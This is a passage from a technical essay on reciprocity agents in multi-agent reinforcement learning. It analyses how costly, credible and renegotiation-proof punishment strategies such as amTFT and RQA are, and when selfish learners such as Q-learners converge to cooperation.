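- **Small incentive.** By their own figures, a partner gains at most a few points a game by cooperating with amTFT, compared with 33 in Coins, so the learner has a much weaker signal to follow.
- **Delayed punishment.** A learner gets its reward for scoring at once and loses points only later, when the agent scores against it. The Pong networks also had no memory with which to connect the two.
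- **Expensive training.** An amTFT agent that uses rollouts simulates batches of games throughout play, and the original Pong policies needed 38,000 games of training.

A learner that keeps defecting under these conditions may do so because the punishment is too weak to deter it, or because it never learned that cooperation yields more reward. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the learner's final reward with what a trained cooperator gets against the same agent. If the cooperator gets more, the learner failed to find the better policy.

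## Punishment that costs more than deterrence requires

If a threat deters every defection, the agent never has to carry it out, and neither player loses anything. The players lose reward when the agent does punish, either by mistake or because the partner defected anyway. Some of that loss may be necessary. The waste is how much more the two players lose than they would have under the least harmful punishment that would still have deterred the partner. It depends on how severe each turn of punishment is, which training determines, and on how many turns there are, which the switching rule determines.

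### What a false alarm costs

In the three-action game at δ = 0.9, a partner gains 1 by defecting, so a punishment has to lower its payoff by slightly more than 1 to deter it. Suppose the agent mistakes noise for a defection of that size, and the partner plays D until the punishment ends. A selfish punisher needs two turns, each of which lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4. Discounted to the moment of the false alarm, the pair loses 2(0.9 + 0.81) = 3.42. A hostile punisher needs only one turn, but that turn lowers the total from 6 to −1, so the pair loses 7 × 0.9 = 6.3.

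| Punishment | Partner's loss | Agent's loss | Pair's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, 2 turns | 1.71 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hostile, 1 turn | 2.70 | 3.60 | 6.30 |
| Selfish, 5 turns | 3.69 | 3.69 | 7.37 |
| Hostile, 2 turns | 5.13 | 6.84 | 11.97 |
| Selfish, forever | 9.00 | 9.00 | 18.00 |

With a severity factor α of 4, amTFT would punish for five turns using the selfish policy and two using the hostile one. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that false alarms lose more payoff as α rises, and here the higher α makes the mild punisher lose more than a single turn of sabotage would. They also suggest raising α after each punishment, to limit how often a persistent defector can exploit the agent. Punishing first offences would then lose little payoff, but in a long game with noisy debits an innocent partner would also face longer and longer punishments.

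Most of the hostile punisher's extra loss comes from punishing more than deterrence requires. The partner loses 2.7 from one turn of sabotage, when a loss of a little over 1 would deter it, and the agent can't sabotage for less than a full turn. But the agent could sabotage after a random 38% of alarms. The partner's expected loss would then be 1.03, still enough to deter it, and the pair's expected loss would fall to 2.39.

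Harsh punishment is sometimes necessary for deterrence. At δ = 0.3, no length of selfish punishment deters the partner, but two turns of sabotage do. With that sabotage, the pair loses 2.73 per false alarm.

When punishment is permanent, a single mistake ends cooperation, so the expected loss depends mainly on how rare mistakes are. Capitaine and colleagues' players never return to cooperation, which is why the limit on false alarms in their statistical test matters so much. They compare the problem to anti-doping enforcement, where officials test whether an athlete's biological markers fit natural variation and impose sanctions only once clean behaviour has become sufficiently unlikely.

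### Just enough punishment, or none

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, calculate how much punishment is best for a whole population. Their players repeatedly meet in a social dilemma and tend to copy others who earn more. An outside institution pays to fine defectors, and welfare is the players' total payoff minus what the institution spends. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best level of spending is either zero or close to the level at which the fine exactly cancels the gain from defecting. When the best level isn't zero, it gets closer to that point as players copy high earners more strongly.

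Fines well below that level can also be wasteful, because they cost money and reduce payoffs without making cooperation the better choice. The best level was often zero. To find a case where the benefits of punishment outweighed the losses, the researchers used a game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 0.2 and raises the other player's by 5. Unlike this institution, a reciprocity agent may rarely have to carry out a successful threat, but the same calculation applies to the punishments it does carry out.

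When false alarms are unavoidable, it may also help to demand less cooperation. Economists studied this problem in cartels, whose members agree to limit output to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analysed how a cartel could police itself when demand is uncertain. An earlier paper, *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981), assumed that each firm sees only its own output and the market price, so it can't tell whether a low price is due to cheating or weak demand. If the price falls below a trigger, every firm produces its ordinary competitive quantity for a fixed period.

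Porter's cartel therefore has a threshold, a punishment length and a selfish punishing policy, much like a reciprocity agent. He found that even with the best threshold and length, the firms should generally agree to produce more than the quantity that maximises their joint profit. Agreeing to produce more leaves them less to gain by cheating, so they can deter it with less punishment. Noisier demand never lowers the best quantity and can raise it. By the same logic, cooperative policies trained to maximise the players' total reward may not be best for an agent whose debits are noisy.

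### Retaliation against punishment

The figures for a false alarm assume that the partner accepts the punishment and then cooperates again. A partner that is also a reciprocity agent may punish back.

Suppose two amTFT agents with selfish punishers play the three-action game. Each punishes for two turns, and one defection is enough to trigger punishment. After a false alarm, the first agent defects for two turns. The second cooperates on the first of these turns, detects the defection, and starts its own two-turn punishment on the next. When the first agent cooperates again, the second is still defecting, so the first punishes again. The cycle never ends, and the pair gets 4 a turn instead of 6.

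A threshold of 2 would prevent this. The second agent would record two debits of 1, bringing its balance to the threshold but not above it, and would keep cooperating. But the balance would stay at 2, so the next false alarm would push it over the threshold.

With hostile punishers, the outcome depends on whether the partner's switching rule measures the other agent's gain or the partner's own loss. An amTFT partner ignores sabotage, because the saboteur gains nothing from it, so the pair loses 5.4 and the episode ends. An RQA partner measures its own loss, which is 4. If its threshold is below 4 and both agents punish with one turn of sabotage, they will take turns sabotaging each other, and the pair will get 0 a turn from then on.

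*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) describes a similar spiral between agents that try to infer each other's intentions when moves sometimes go wrong. If one agent retaliates by mistake, the other correctly infers hostile intent and retaliates in turn, and the pair can stay hostile. Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, the same mistake causes only a brief disturbance. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coins tournament, two amTFT agents earned nearly as much as two unconditional cooperators, so lasting spirals were evidently uncommon there.

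### Zapping in Clean Up

In the smaller Clean Up game that Morri and colleagues used to test RQA, punishment can easily hurt the punisher. Zapping a partner removes it from play for five rounds. During that time it can't clean the river, so dirt builds up and fewer apples grow for either player.

The table shows the results and their spreads over five runs. The zap figures cover RQA agents over all of training, and the other figures come from the last ten episodes.

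| Measure | Two cooperative RQA agents | Cooperative RQA and PPO | Switching RQA and PPO | Two PPO agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted zaps (thousands) | 11 ± 1.7 | 31 ± 18 | 60 ± 29 | – |
| Successful zaps (thousands) | 3.3 ± 0.6 | 6 ± 5 | 12 ± 5 | – |
| Dirt cleaned by a PPO agent | – | 160 ± 90 | 189 ± 22 | 160 ± 40 |
| Apples collected by a PPO agent | – | 100 ± 60 | 80 ± 29 | 40 ± 40 |
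| Players' total reward | – | 18 ± 5 | 16 ± 2 | 14 ± 5 |

Attempted zaps rose from 11,000 in cooperative self-play to 60,000 for the switching agent, but the punishing policy accounts for only part of that increase. An RQA agent that always cooperated attempted 31,000 zaps when its partner was a PPO agent, and adding the punishing policy raised this by roughly 29,000.

In return, the PPO agent cleaned about 29 more units of dirt, but the players' total reward was 16 with switching and 18 without it. If the apple counts cover all ten episodes and the total reward is an average per episode, as the sizes of the numbers suggest, the RQA agent's punishment lowered the PPO agent's reward from about 10 to 8 per episode without raising the RQA agent's own reward, which stayed at about 8.

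These differences between the two RQA agents are all uncertain because the ranges overlap. The total of 16 lies well within the spread around 18, so the experiment doesn't establish that switching lowered welfare. Morri and colleagues conclude only that switching may bring limited benefit when the main difficulty is coordination. They also tested only one switching agent in this game. A milder punisher might have got the same extra cleaning with fewer zaps, or it might have got no extra cleaning.

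### Punishing a different idea of fairness

An agent can also waste punishment on a partner that is cooperating by a different standard. Stastny and colleagues tested this with their hostile version of amTFT in the asymmetric Coin Game. This variant of Coins has shared coins that both players must step on together. Collecting the shared coins maximises the total reward but benefits one player more. In a fairer arrangement, the disadvantaged player sometimes takes a coin of its own colour instead.

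The researchers trained some agents to maximise the total reward and others to maximise the total minus a penalty for inequality. They then paired agents from separate training runs. A score of 0 means cooperation failed completely, and a score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two standards.

| Standard accepted by the agent in the first seat | Second agent: total reward | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: either |
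|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents that maximised the total scored 0.82. Pairing one of them with an inequity-averse agent gave 0.12 in one seating arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because only one of the seats is disadvantaged. An inequity-averse agent in that seat takes coins of its own colour, which its partner treats as defection and punishes. In the advantaged seat, it would let its partner do the same, but a partner that maximises the total never does, so there is nothing to punish.

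The type of punishing policy probably lowered the already low score. These agents punish by blocking every coin, whereas selfish punishers would have kept collecting their own coins and so still earned some reward during the disagreement.

Agents with different training don't always do worse together. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, mixed pairs did better than identical ones when the negotiators' goals conflicted most. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini reached a joint efficiency of 79.8% together, compared with 68.2% and 63.7% when each negotiated with a copy of itself. Those models could discuss a disagreement, whereas an amTFT agent can only cooperate or punish.

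### How both agents end up at their minimax values

Permanent punishment makes such disagreements worse. Stastny and colleagues prove that two agents with different standards can both end up at or below their minimax values if each follows its preferred arrangement until the other's action departs from it, then switches permanently to its minimax action. The proof applies to repeated games with a single state, where the arrangements involve no randomness and each player's minimax value is lower than its payoff from its own preferred arrangement.

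The proof follows the agents step by step:

1. Because the arrangements conflict, one agent eventually takes an action that the other's arrangement doesn't allow. The other switches to its minimax action.
2. The first agent now gets at most its minimax value. Its preferred arrangement would have paid more, so at some point its partner's behaviour must differ from that arrangement, and the first agent switches too.
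3. Both now play their minimax actions. Even the best reply to such an action earns only the minimax value, so neither agent can be getting more than that.

Players who punish each other may get much less than their minimax values. In the two-option game, the first option gives the players 4 and 1, and the second gives them 2 each. If the first player insists on the first option and the second player on the second, both get 0 on every turn, although their minimax values are 2 and 1. These choices are also their minimax actions when neither can randomise. Each player could get its minimax value by giving in to the other. The punishment is wasted because neither player could have gained by deviating from an agreed option, so there was nothing to deter.

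### Accepting more than one standard

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one of them. When its partner behaves unexpectedly, the agent checks whether the behaviour fits a different welfare function. If it does, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only if it detects a real defection.

In the pairing that scored 0.12, letting the agent that maximised the total accept either standard raised the score to 0.91. When the inequity-averse agent had that flexibility instead, the score rose to 0.69. In the two-option game, agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. A person must still list the acceptable standards and write the procedure for switching between them.

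Flexibility also makes an agent exploitable. If it accepts both standards and its partner accepts only one, the pair uses the partner's. In the two-option game, a flexible first player facing a stubborn second player gets 2 instead of 4. That is better than the 0 it would get by refusing, but the second player has raised its own payoff from 1 to 2 by being stubborn. If both designers try to benefit this way, their agents punish each other again.

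Stastny and colleagues argue that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. If both players' policies in each arrangement are best responses to each other, an agent that insists on its own arrangement can't earn more than it would by adopting its partner's. Agents that make concessions can do better against a wide range of partners, but their policies no longer form an equilibrium, and a partner can exploit them.

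### Adjusting how hard to punish

amTFT adjusts the length of its punishment to the partner's gain, but the severity of each turn depends on a network that doesn't change during play. In an RQA agent, both are fixed once training ends. Tang and colleagues designed a method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, that adjusts severity and also punishes less often when punishment isn't working. It uses fines added to the game instead of a separate punishing policy, which makes severity easy to change.

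A network called the defection predictor first learns which of a partner's actions would most reduce the agent's own reward. It assigns each action a probability, with higher probabilities for more harmful actions, and a bonus for variety keeps it from concentrating on just one. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely. The size of the fine is then proportional to

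w = σ(a) / max σ

where σ(a) is the probability assigned to the partner's action and max σ is the highest probability assigned to any action. The most harmful action gets the full fine, with w = 1. The punisher also pays a cost proportional to w.

Tang and colleagues tested the scaling in a public goods game, where players can contribute to a shared pot that is multiplied and divided equally, modified to allow partial contributions. The weight was 1 for a player that contributed nothing, 0.79 for one that contributed 0.1, 0.70 for one that contributed 0.2, and 0 for a full contributor. In a modified stag hunt, the weights for three increasingly harmful ways of hunting alone were 0.360, 0.543 and 1.

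These weights compare an action only with the worst one available at that moment. Suppose a partner has four nearly harmless options, to which the predictor assigns probabilities of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24. The first option's probability is slightly above one in four, so that option counts as a defection and receives the full fine.

The maximum fine can also be larger than deterrence requires. In the ordinary public goods game, five players each have 1 to contribute, and the pot is tripled and split equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so a player gains 0.4 by defecting. The four other players can each fine a defector, so individual fines above 0.1 should be enough to deter it. In the experiments, a maximum fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punishment cost tested. The main setting, however, was a maximum fine of 0.7, with an equal cost to the punisher.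 If all four punish at full strength, the defector gains 0.4 but loses 2.8 in fines, and the punishers together lose another 2.8.

The second adjustment reduces the probability of punishing. The agent divides play into time windows and checks after each one whether the partner is defecting less often. The probability starts at 1 and falls as punishment fails in a larger share of windows. Windows with very few defections don't count as failures, since punishment may be keeping defection rare.

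Tang and colleagues removed each component in turn and measured the players' combined reward from the game.

| Version | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.628 | 119.618 | 18.96 | 439.283 |
| Untrained defection predictor | 0.010 | 31.804 | 0.014 | 60.645 |
| Punishment probability fixed at 1 | 24.617 | 119.458 | 18.959 | 438.760 |

Punishment was almost useless without a trained predictor, while fixing the probability at 1 barely changed the rewards. These rewards exclude the fines and the costs of imposing them, so they don't measure how much waste the adjustment prevented. There was probably little waste to prevent in self-play, because the agents learned to avoid punishment and seldom defected. But against partners programmed always to defect, the full method punished less and less, while the version with a fixed probability kept punishing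 at a high rate.

Punishing less when punishment fails saves the agent money, but it also rewards a partner for continuing to defect. The method treats its first two windows as successes by default. If a partner defects at a steady rate from the start, the probability of punishment falls to one half after one more window and to 10% after nine more.

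## Whether the threat to punish is credible

A hostile punisher in the three-action game loses reward whenever it punishes. If the partner plays D (defect), the punisher gets −1 from S (sabotage) but would get 2 from D, so sabotaging gives it 3 less that turn. The defection has already happened by then, and if cooperation will resume next turn either way, sabotage brings no later benefit at any discount factor. A partner that expects the punisher to pursue its own reward can work this out in advance and ignore the threat.

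### Subgame perfection

A subgame is the part of a game that remains after some history of play. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are best responses to each other in every subgame, including those that follow an unexpected defection. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) points out that a threat of endless minimax punishment can support a Nash equilibrium that isn't subgame perfect. The threat keeps everyone cooperating, but if somebody did deviate, the others might not want to carry it out.

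A threat to punish can be credible if skipping the punishment leaves the punisher worse off. Suppose both players cooperate again after one turn of sabotage, but defect forever if the agent skips the sabotage. Skipping gains the agent 3 at once, but it then loses 1 on every later turn because it gets 2 instead of 3. Punishing is therefore worthwhile if the discounted total of those losses, δ/(1 − δ), is at least 3, so δ must be at least 0.75.

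Deterring the partner takes much less patience, since one turn of sabotage is enough whenever δ exceeds 1/3. When δ is between 1/3 and 0.75, the threat of sabotage deters the partner only if it believes the agent will follow through. At δ = 0.4, for example, the partner would lose 1.2 from sabotage, but it can work out that the agent would rather skip it. The partner then expects endless mutual defection, from which it would lose only 0.67, so it defects.

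Above δ = 1/2, endless mutual defection deters the partner without sabotage. So if the two players are equally patient, this kind of sabotage is credible only where a selfish punisher would already succeed. The sabotage becomes useful when the agent is more patient than its partner. With discount factors of 0.9 for the agent and 0.4 for the partner, the agent would carry out the sabotage, and no selfish punishment would deter the partner.

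### Why selfish punishment is easier to believe

A selfish agent needs no further threat to make it punish a defecting partner, because D is already its best move against that partner. Fudenberg and Maskin credit James Friedman with the general result that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than an equilibrium of the one-shot game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium forever. The threat is subgame perfect because no player gains by departing alone from the equilibrium.

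The same property limits how much the punishment can lower the partner's payoff. In an equilibrium the partner also plays its best reply, so it gets at least its minimax value and often more, as in the three-action game. This trade-off does not appear in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is an equilibrium that also holds each player to its minimax value.

With trained policies, credibility also depends on whether selfish self-play reached an equilibrium. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem covers only the partner's incentives, so it doesn't show that the agent has an incentive to punish.

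### Punishing a player that fails to punish

An older solution, from Robert Aumann, Lloyd Shapley and Ariel Rubinstein, is to punish anyone who skips a punishment, then anyone who skips that second punishment, and so on. It works when players don't discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin show that it can fail when players do discount the future and punishing hurts the punisher more than the target.

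The three-action game has this problem because a turn of sabotage lowers the saboteur's payoff by 4 and a defecting target's by only 3. At δ = 0.9, one turn of sabotage deters the partner, but the agent will carry it out only if the partner threatens two turns in return for skipping it. The partner will carry out those two only if the agent threatens three, and the next lengths needed are 5, 9 and 20. No threat can make a player carry out the 20 turns, because sabotaging for 20 turns and then cooperating forever is worth about −5 to the saboteur, while skipping the sabotage is worth at least 2 even if the other player responds by sabotaging forever.

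In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, both punish at once. After any deviation, each plays its minimax action against the other for a fixed number of turns, and any departure restarts the count. In the three-action game, both players could sabotage for one turn, getting −1 each, and then cooperate. A player that defected during that turn would get 0, a gain of 1, but the restart would give it −1 instead of 3 on the next turn. Complying is therefore at least as good as defecting if 4δ is at least 1. The original defection also gains 1 and loses 4δ, so the threat is credible at every discount factor where it deters defection. The minimum discount factor, 1/4, is also the lowest at which any punishment can sustain constant cooperation in this game.

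Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, proves more generally that a simple plan with one fixed punishment for each player can support any course of play that a subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce. A player's punishment is the same for every deviation, including a deviation from the punishment itself. With two players, the plan consists of three paths: the intended play and a punishment for each player.

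An amTFT agent bases the length of the punishment on the partner's gain. Neither it nor Morri and colleagues' RQA agent restarts the punishment if the partner resists. The partner's best reply to sabotage is therefore to defect, which leaves the agent with the full temptation of 3. Adding a restart to one-sided sabotage wouldn't help much. An agent that kept skipping would get 2 on every turn, the same as under permanent mutual defection, so the threshold would still be 0.75.

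With three or more players, there may be no set of actions that minimaxes everyone at once. For these games, Fudenberg and Maskin propose giving the players who punish a slightly higher payoff afterwards. The same kind of reward could offset the agent's 3-point loss from sabotage. At δ = 0.9, this would take an extra third of a point on every later turn. The players must be able to reward the punishers without also rewarding the offender. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, this is impossible because all three players always receive the same payoff.

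### When both sides would rather forgive

Subgame perfection rules out threats that one player would abandon alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, consider players who can talk after a defection and agree to abandon the punishment together. Both get 2 under mutual defection, so both would rather overlook the offence and get 3. If the partner expects such an agreement, it has little reason to cooperate in the first place.

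Farrell and Maskin call a subgame-perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation it prescribes is better for both players than another. Defecting forever passes this test trivially, because it has only one continuation. A plan that sustains cooperation can pass only if the punisher does at least as well during the punishment as it would by forgiving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a punishment can meet this condition by having the offender cooperate while the punisher defects.

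In the three-action game, one turn of penance gives the agent 4 and the partner 0. The partner loses as much as it would from sabotage, but now the agent prefers punishing to forgiving. The partner might still refuse the penance by defecting, which gives it 2 instead of 0. If this restarts the penance, the partner loses 3 on the next turn, so it does at least as well by accepting if δ is at least 2/3.

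| Punishment in the three-action game | Deters when δ exceeds | Both follow it when δ is at least | Would both rather forgive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection forever | 1/2 | Any value | Yes |
| One turn of sabotage, backed by mutual defection forever | 1/3 | 3/4 | Yes |
| One turn of mutual sabotage, with restarts | 1/4 | 1/4 | Yes |
| One turn of penance, with restarts | 1/3 | 2/3 | No |

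Under CCC, an agent judges its partner by the agent's own average reward. This rule comes closest to penance because the punishment lasts until the partner has made up for the damage.

Some games have no suitable penance. Farrell and Maskin analyse a version of rock-paper-scissors where the winner gets 1 and both players get 0 for a tie, and find that only the payoffs of the one-shot equilibrium are weakly renegotiation-proof. When two firms compete on price, they can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32% of it. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, found an error in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general theorem and repaired the proof with slightly stricter conditions. The penance above doesn't depend on that theorem, because its incentives can be checked directly.

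### Two tit-for-tat players

Two sufficiently patient tit-for-tat players are best responses to each other, but in general they aren't perfect best responses. Lerer and Peysakhovich define a best response as optimal in the states that the two policies actually reach, and a perfect best response as optimal in every possible state. They also write that two tit-for-tat players are not an equilibrium, because the best reply to a player committed to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But while both players cooperate, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation produce the same moves and payoffs, and they differ only after a defection.

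In Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only when the discount factor δ is exactly 1/3. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting, and the retaliator gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. If it forgives, it gets 3 every turn, so retaliating is worthwhile only if δ is at most 1/3. A player considering deliberate defection faces the same choice, so the threat of retaliation deters defection only if δ is at least 1/3.

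With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used in earlier examples, no discount factor works. The same comparison requires δ to be exactly 2/3, but tit-for-tat also requires players to keep defecting once both have defected, which is worthwhile only if δ is at most 1/4. Kalai, Samet and Stanford, in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, derive the exact conditions and conclude that this sensitivity appears to rule out such equilibria as reasonable solutions.

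Lerer and Peysakhovich name two strategies with a memory of one round that can be full equilibria: grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. A player using win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. If both use it and one defects, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. Neither gains by skipping the round of defection, and in Morri and colleagues' game the threat deters defection once δ reaches 1/2.

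Like win-stay, lose-shift, an amTFT agent returns to cooperation after a period of mutual defection. But two amTFT agents keep separate counts, so one may be punishing while the other is still cooperating. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem implies that the best reply to an amTFT agent that is cooperating is to cooperate, so a second amTFT agent that punished it would be acting against its own interests.

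### A program as a commitment

An engineer could reply that doubts about credibility don't apply to a reciprocity agent, because its program is fixed. When the switching rule selects the punishing policy, the network outputs S even if that lowers the agent's own reward.

Clifton and Riché build this reply into their model in *Towards cooperation in learning games*. The people the agents act for, called principals, choose learning algorithms before play begins. A learning equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of that choice, so neither principal could gain by submitting a different algorithm. Jacq and colleagues prove that their Foolproof algorithm is a learning equilibrium in repeated symmetric games. Neither paper's definition requires the agent's later punishments to be in its own interest.

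A principal can have a good reason to submit a program that punishes at a loss, because if the threat always works, the program never has to carry it out. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new selfish partners against a fixed player in Coins, the fixed player earned more as an amTFT agent than as a purely selfish one. When deterrence failed, Clifton and Riché's agents carried out their threats, punishing a selfish learner and receiving low payoffs themselves. Clifton and Riché regard this as expected behaviour.

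Even a small chance of facing such a program can sustain cooperation in a game with a known end. Without that chance, the threat fails because players have no future cooperation to protect on the last turn, so they defect then, and the same reasoning applies to each turn before it. Fudenberg and Maskin add a small probability that a player is "crazy" and follows a set plan whatever its payoff, much as a fixed program does. Suppose that plan is to cooperate until someone deviates and then defect. If payoffs aren't discounted, their bound for the three-action game implies that a self-interested player cooperates while at least 5/ε − 3 turns remain, where ε is the probability of facing a crazy player, or 97 turns when ε is 5%.

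**Agents that keep learning.** A commitment covers only the parts of the agent that stay fixed. Morri and colleagues' learning agent updates its punishing policy during play, but its training objective still includes the hostile term, so further learning need not weaken the threat. They suggest that a future version could also learn when to switch and for how long. If it learned this only from its own reward, each act of sabotage would immediately lower that reward, and any benefit would come later, if the partner changed its behaviour. Against a partner that never changed, the agent would learn to stop sabotaging. Clifton and Riché avoid this by fixing the learning algorithm, including the punishing policy's objective, while letting the policies change.

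**Operators who can intervene.** A person who can retrain the agent or switch it off can still decide whether to continue the punishment, a choice the program was meant to remove. An operator has a reason to stop an agent that is losing 3 points a turn, and two operators can agree to restart both agents in cooperation. Operators have plenty of time to interrupt a permanent punishment, whereas a one-turn punishment may end before anyone notices.

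The partner then has to estimate how likely the punishment is. At δ = 0.9, one turn of sabotage reduces its payoff by 2.7, so it cooperates if it thinks the probability of punishment is above 37%. Two turns of selfish punishment reduce its payoff by only 1.71, so the probability has to be above 58%. The threat of sabotage can therefore work when the partner is less sure it will be punished, but it also gives the operator more reason to intervene.

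A commitment to punish deters only a partner that knows about it. Lerer and Peysakhovich's theorem assumes an omniscient partner, but their agent is built to meet an unknown partner for a single game. If that partner can't inspect the agent's code and has never been punished, it may defect without expecting any response. In that case, the threat doesn't deter the partner, but the agent still punishes it.

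Clifton and Riché test nearly the opposite case, an "exploiter" that knows how much evidence the agent needs before it punishes. The exploiter simulates the agent's test and defects only when it predicts that the agent won't notice. The agent still reached cooperative payoffs, which suggests that the exploiter came to anticipate punishment. But knowing the rule can also help a partner cheat. Clifton and Riché calculated which programs two principals would choose in a Prisoner's Dilemma lasting 4,000 steps. In equilibrium, the second principal submitted an exploiter 12% of the time.

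In other experiments, the partners learned about punishment by playing repeatedly against agents that retaliated. These partners were Lerer and Peysakhovich's new learners, the PPO agents in Morri and colleagues' matrix games, and the selfish learners that Jacq and colleagues tested. Their cooperation is evidence that punishment can teach a learner to cooperate, but it provides little evidence about whether an untested threat would deter a partner at the first meeting.

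Learning from punishment can also be slow. Lerer and Peysakhovich found that new learners made much slower progress against a fully trained selfish policy, because it grabbed the coins so quickly that they had little chance to learn. The learner may also not recognise a punishment as a response to what it did. Clifton and Riché's agents therefore announce when they are punishing, and an agent that receives this signal does not punish back.

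## When the trained policies collude

Either of a reciprocity agent's trained policies can collude. The punishing policy comes from self-play between two selfish learners, which sometimes discover cooperation. When they do, the resulting policy does little harm to a partner that plays along. The cooperative policy is trained to maximise the players' joint reward, which they may earn at the expense of people outside the game.

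### A punishing policy that has learned to cooperate

Morri and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. If selfish self-play in this game settles on win-stay, lose-shift, the trained networks cooperate only after both players have made the same move. When an amTFT agent punishes with one of these networks, a partner's defection leads to a single round of mutual defection. The moves then match, so both networks go back to cooperating while the punishment is still running. The partner loses 2, by earning 1 instead of 3 in that single round, however long the punishment lasts.

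This is enough to deter a patient partner from a single defection, which gains it 1. But an agent with noisy debits needs a threshold. At a threshold of 2.5, the partner can defect three times and gain 3 before the agent responds, and punishment takes back at most 2, however long it lasts. A punisher that always defected would take back 3.8 in two turns at δ = 0.9.

The network still somewhat harms a partner that keeps defecting. It alternates between defection and cooperation, so the partner gets 1 and 4 in turn and averages 2.5 instead of 3.

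### How selfish learners reach cooperation

Whether selfish training produces such a policy depends on the learner. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment with one round of memory, cooperation became reliable only once the game was no longer a dilemma. Mutual defection gave a reward of 0 and mutual cooperation a reward of 1, and each round had a 5% chance of being the last. The learners used policy gradient, which adjusts action probabilities directly. Their policies could have represented tit-for-tat, grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, but constant defection is simpler, and learners often reach simple equilibria from a wider range of starting points.

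Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that a different learner can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. Their Q-learner keeps a table that estimates the value of cooperating and of defecting after each of the four possible previous rounds, and it usually plays the move with the higher estimate. Both players share one table. Win-stay, lose-shift can be a resting point of this learning only if the discount factor is above

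(r_DC − r_CC) / (r_CC − r_DD)

where r_DC is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, r_CC the payoff for mutual cooperation and r_DD the payoff for mutual defection. In the game above, this limit is 1/2.

The proof also needs optimistic starting estimates. With the same payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6, the estimate for cooperating after mutual defection has to start between 2.5 and 4.375, and the estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation between 4.375 and 7.5. These numbers come from the three stages of learning:

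1. Both players defect every round, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. The estimate for defecting after mutual defection sinks towards that figure until it falls below the untouched estimate for cooperating, and both players try cooperation.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. Starting from a round of defection, alternating is worth 4.375. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation sinks towards this value and falls below the estimate for cooperating.
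3. Both players now cooperate every round, which is worth 7.5. The estimate for cooperating rises towards 7.5, so nothing pulls them away again.

This version of the learner never experiments by picking the other move. Bertrand and colleagues prove that learners that occasionally do so will cooperate with high probability if the experiments are rare enough and each update is small enough. However, they also count the alternating policy of the second stage as cooperative. When the learners experimented 20% of the time, cooperation disappeared. A neural network that first played against a random opponent and then against itself also reached win-stay, lose-shift.

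The shared table makes the proof's conditions much easier to meet than they would be in ordinary training. When neither player experiments, both always change course in the same round, so neither ever gets the payoff of 0 for cooperating alone. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, but they cite simulations in which learners with separate tables cooperated most of the time.

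In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) give each learner its own table. In their game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b. Grim trigger is stable if the discount factor is above c/b, and win-stay, lose-shift is stable if it is above c/(b − c). When b is three times c, these thresholds are 1/3 and 1/2. Constant defection is also stable, but the learners estimate values from small samples, and the resulting noise can move them away from defection. In simulations, they reliably ended up with win-stay, lose-shift.

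| Selfish learners | What they observe | Where training led |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | Previous round | Reliable cooperation only when cooperating was dominant |
| Q-learning, shared table (Bertrand and colleagues) | Previous round | Win-stay, lose-shift from optimistic estimates |
| Q-learning, separate tables (Geng and colleagues) | Previous round | Win-stay, lose-shift with patient learners |
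| Coins and Pong networks (Lerer and Peysakhovich) | Current board or screen | Taking every coin, trying to win every point |

These results are compatible because the learners differ in their algorithms, starting points and how much they experiment. They mean that a designer can't assume selfish training will produce defection just because the game is a social dilemma.

### What a policy without memory can do

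The networks in the last row could not have learned to reciprocate, because they see only the current board or screen, which holds no record of the partner's earlier moves. A recurrent network can keep such a record because it carries information from one step to the next. Lerer and Peysakhovich removed the recurrent layer from the standard code they used for Pong because they found it unnecessary. Restoring it to make the punishing policy more skilful might also make that policy more cooperative, since it could then learn to reciprocate.

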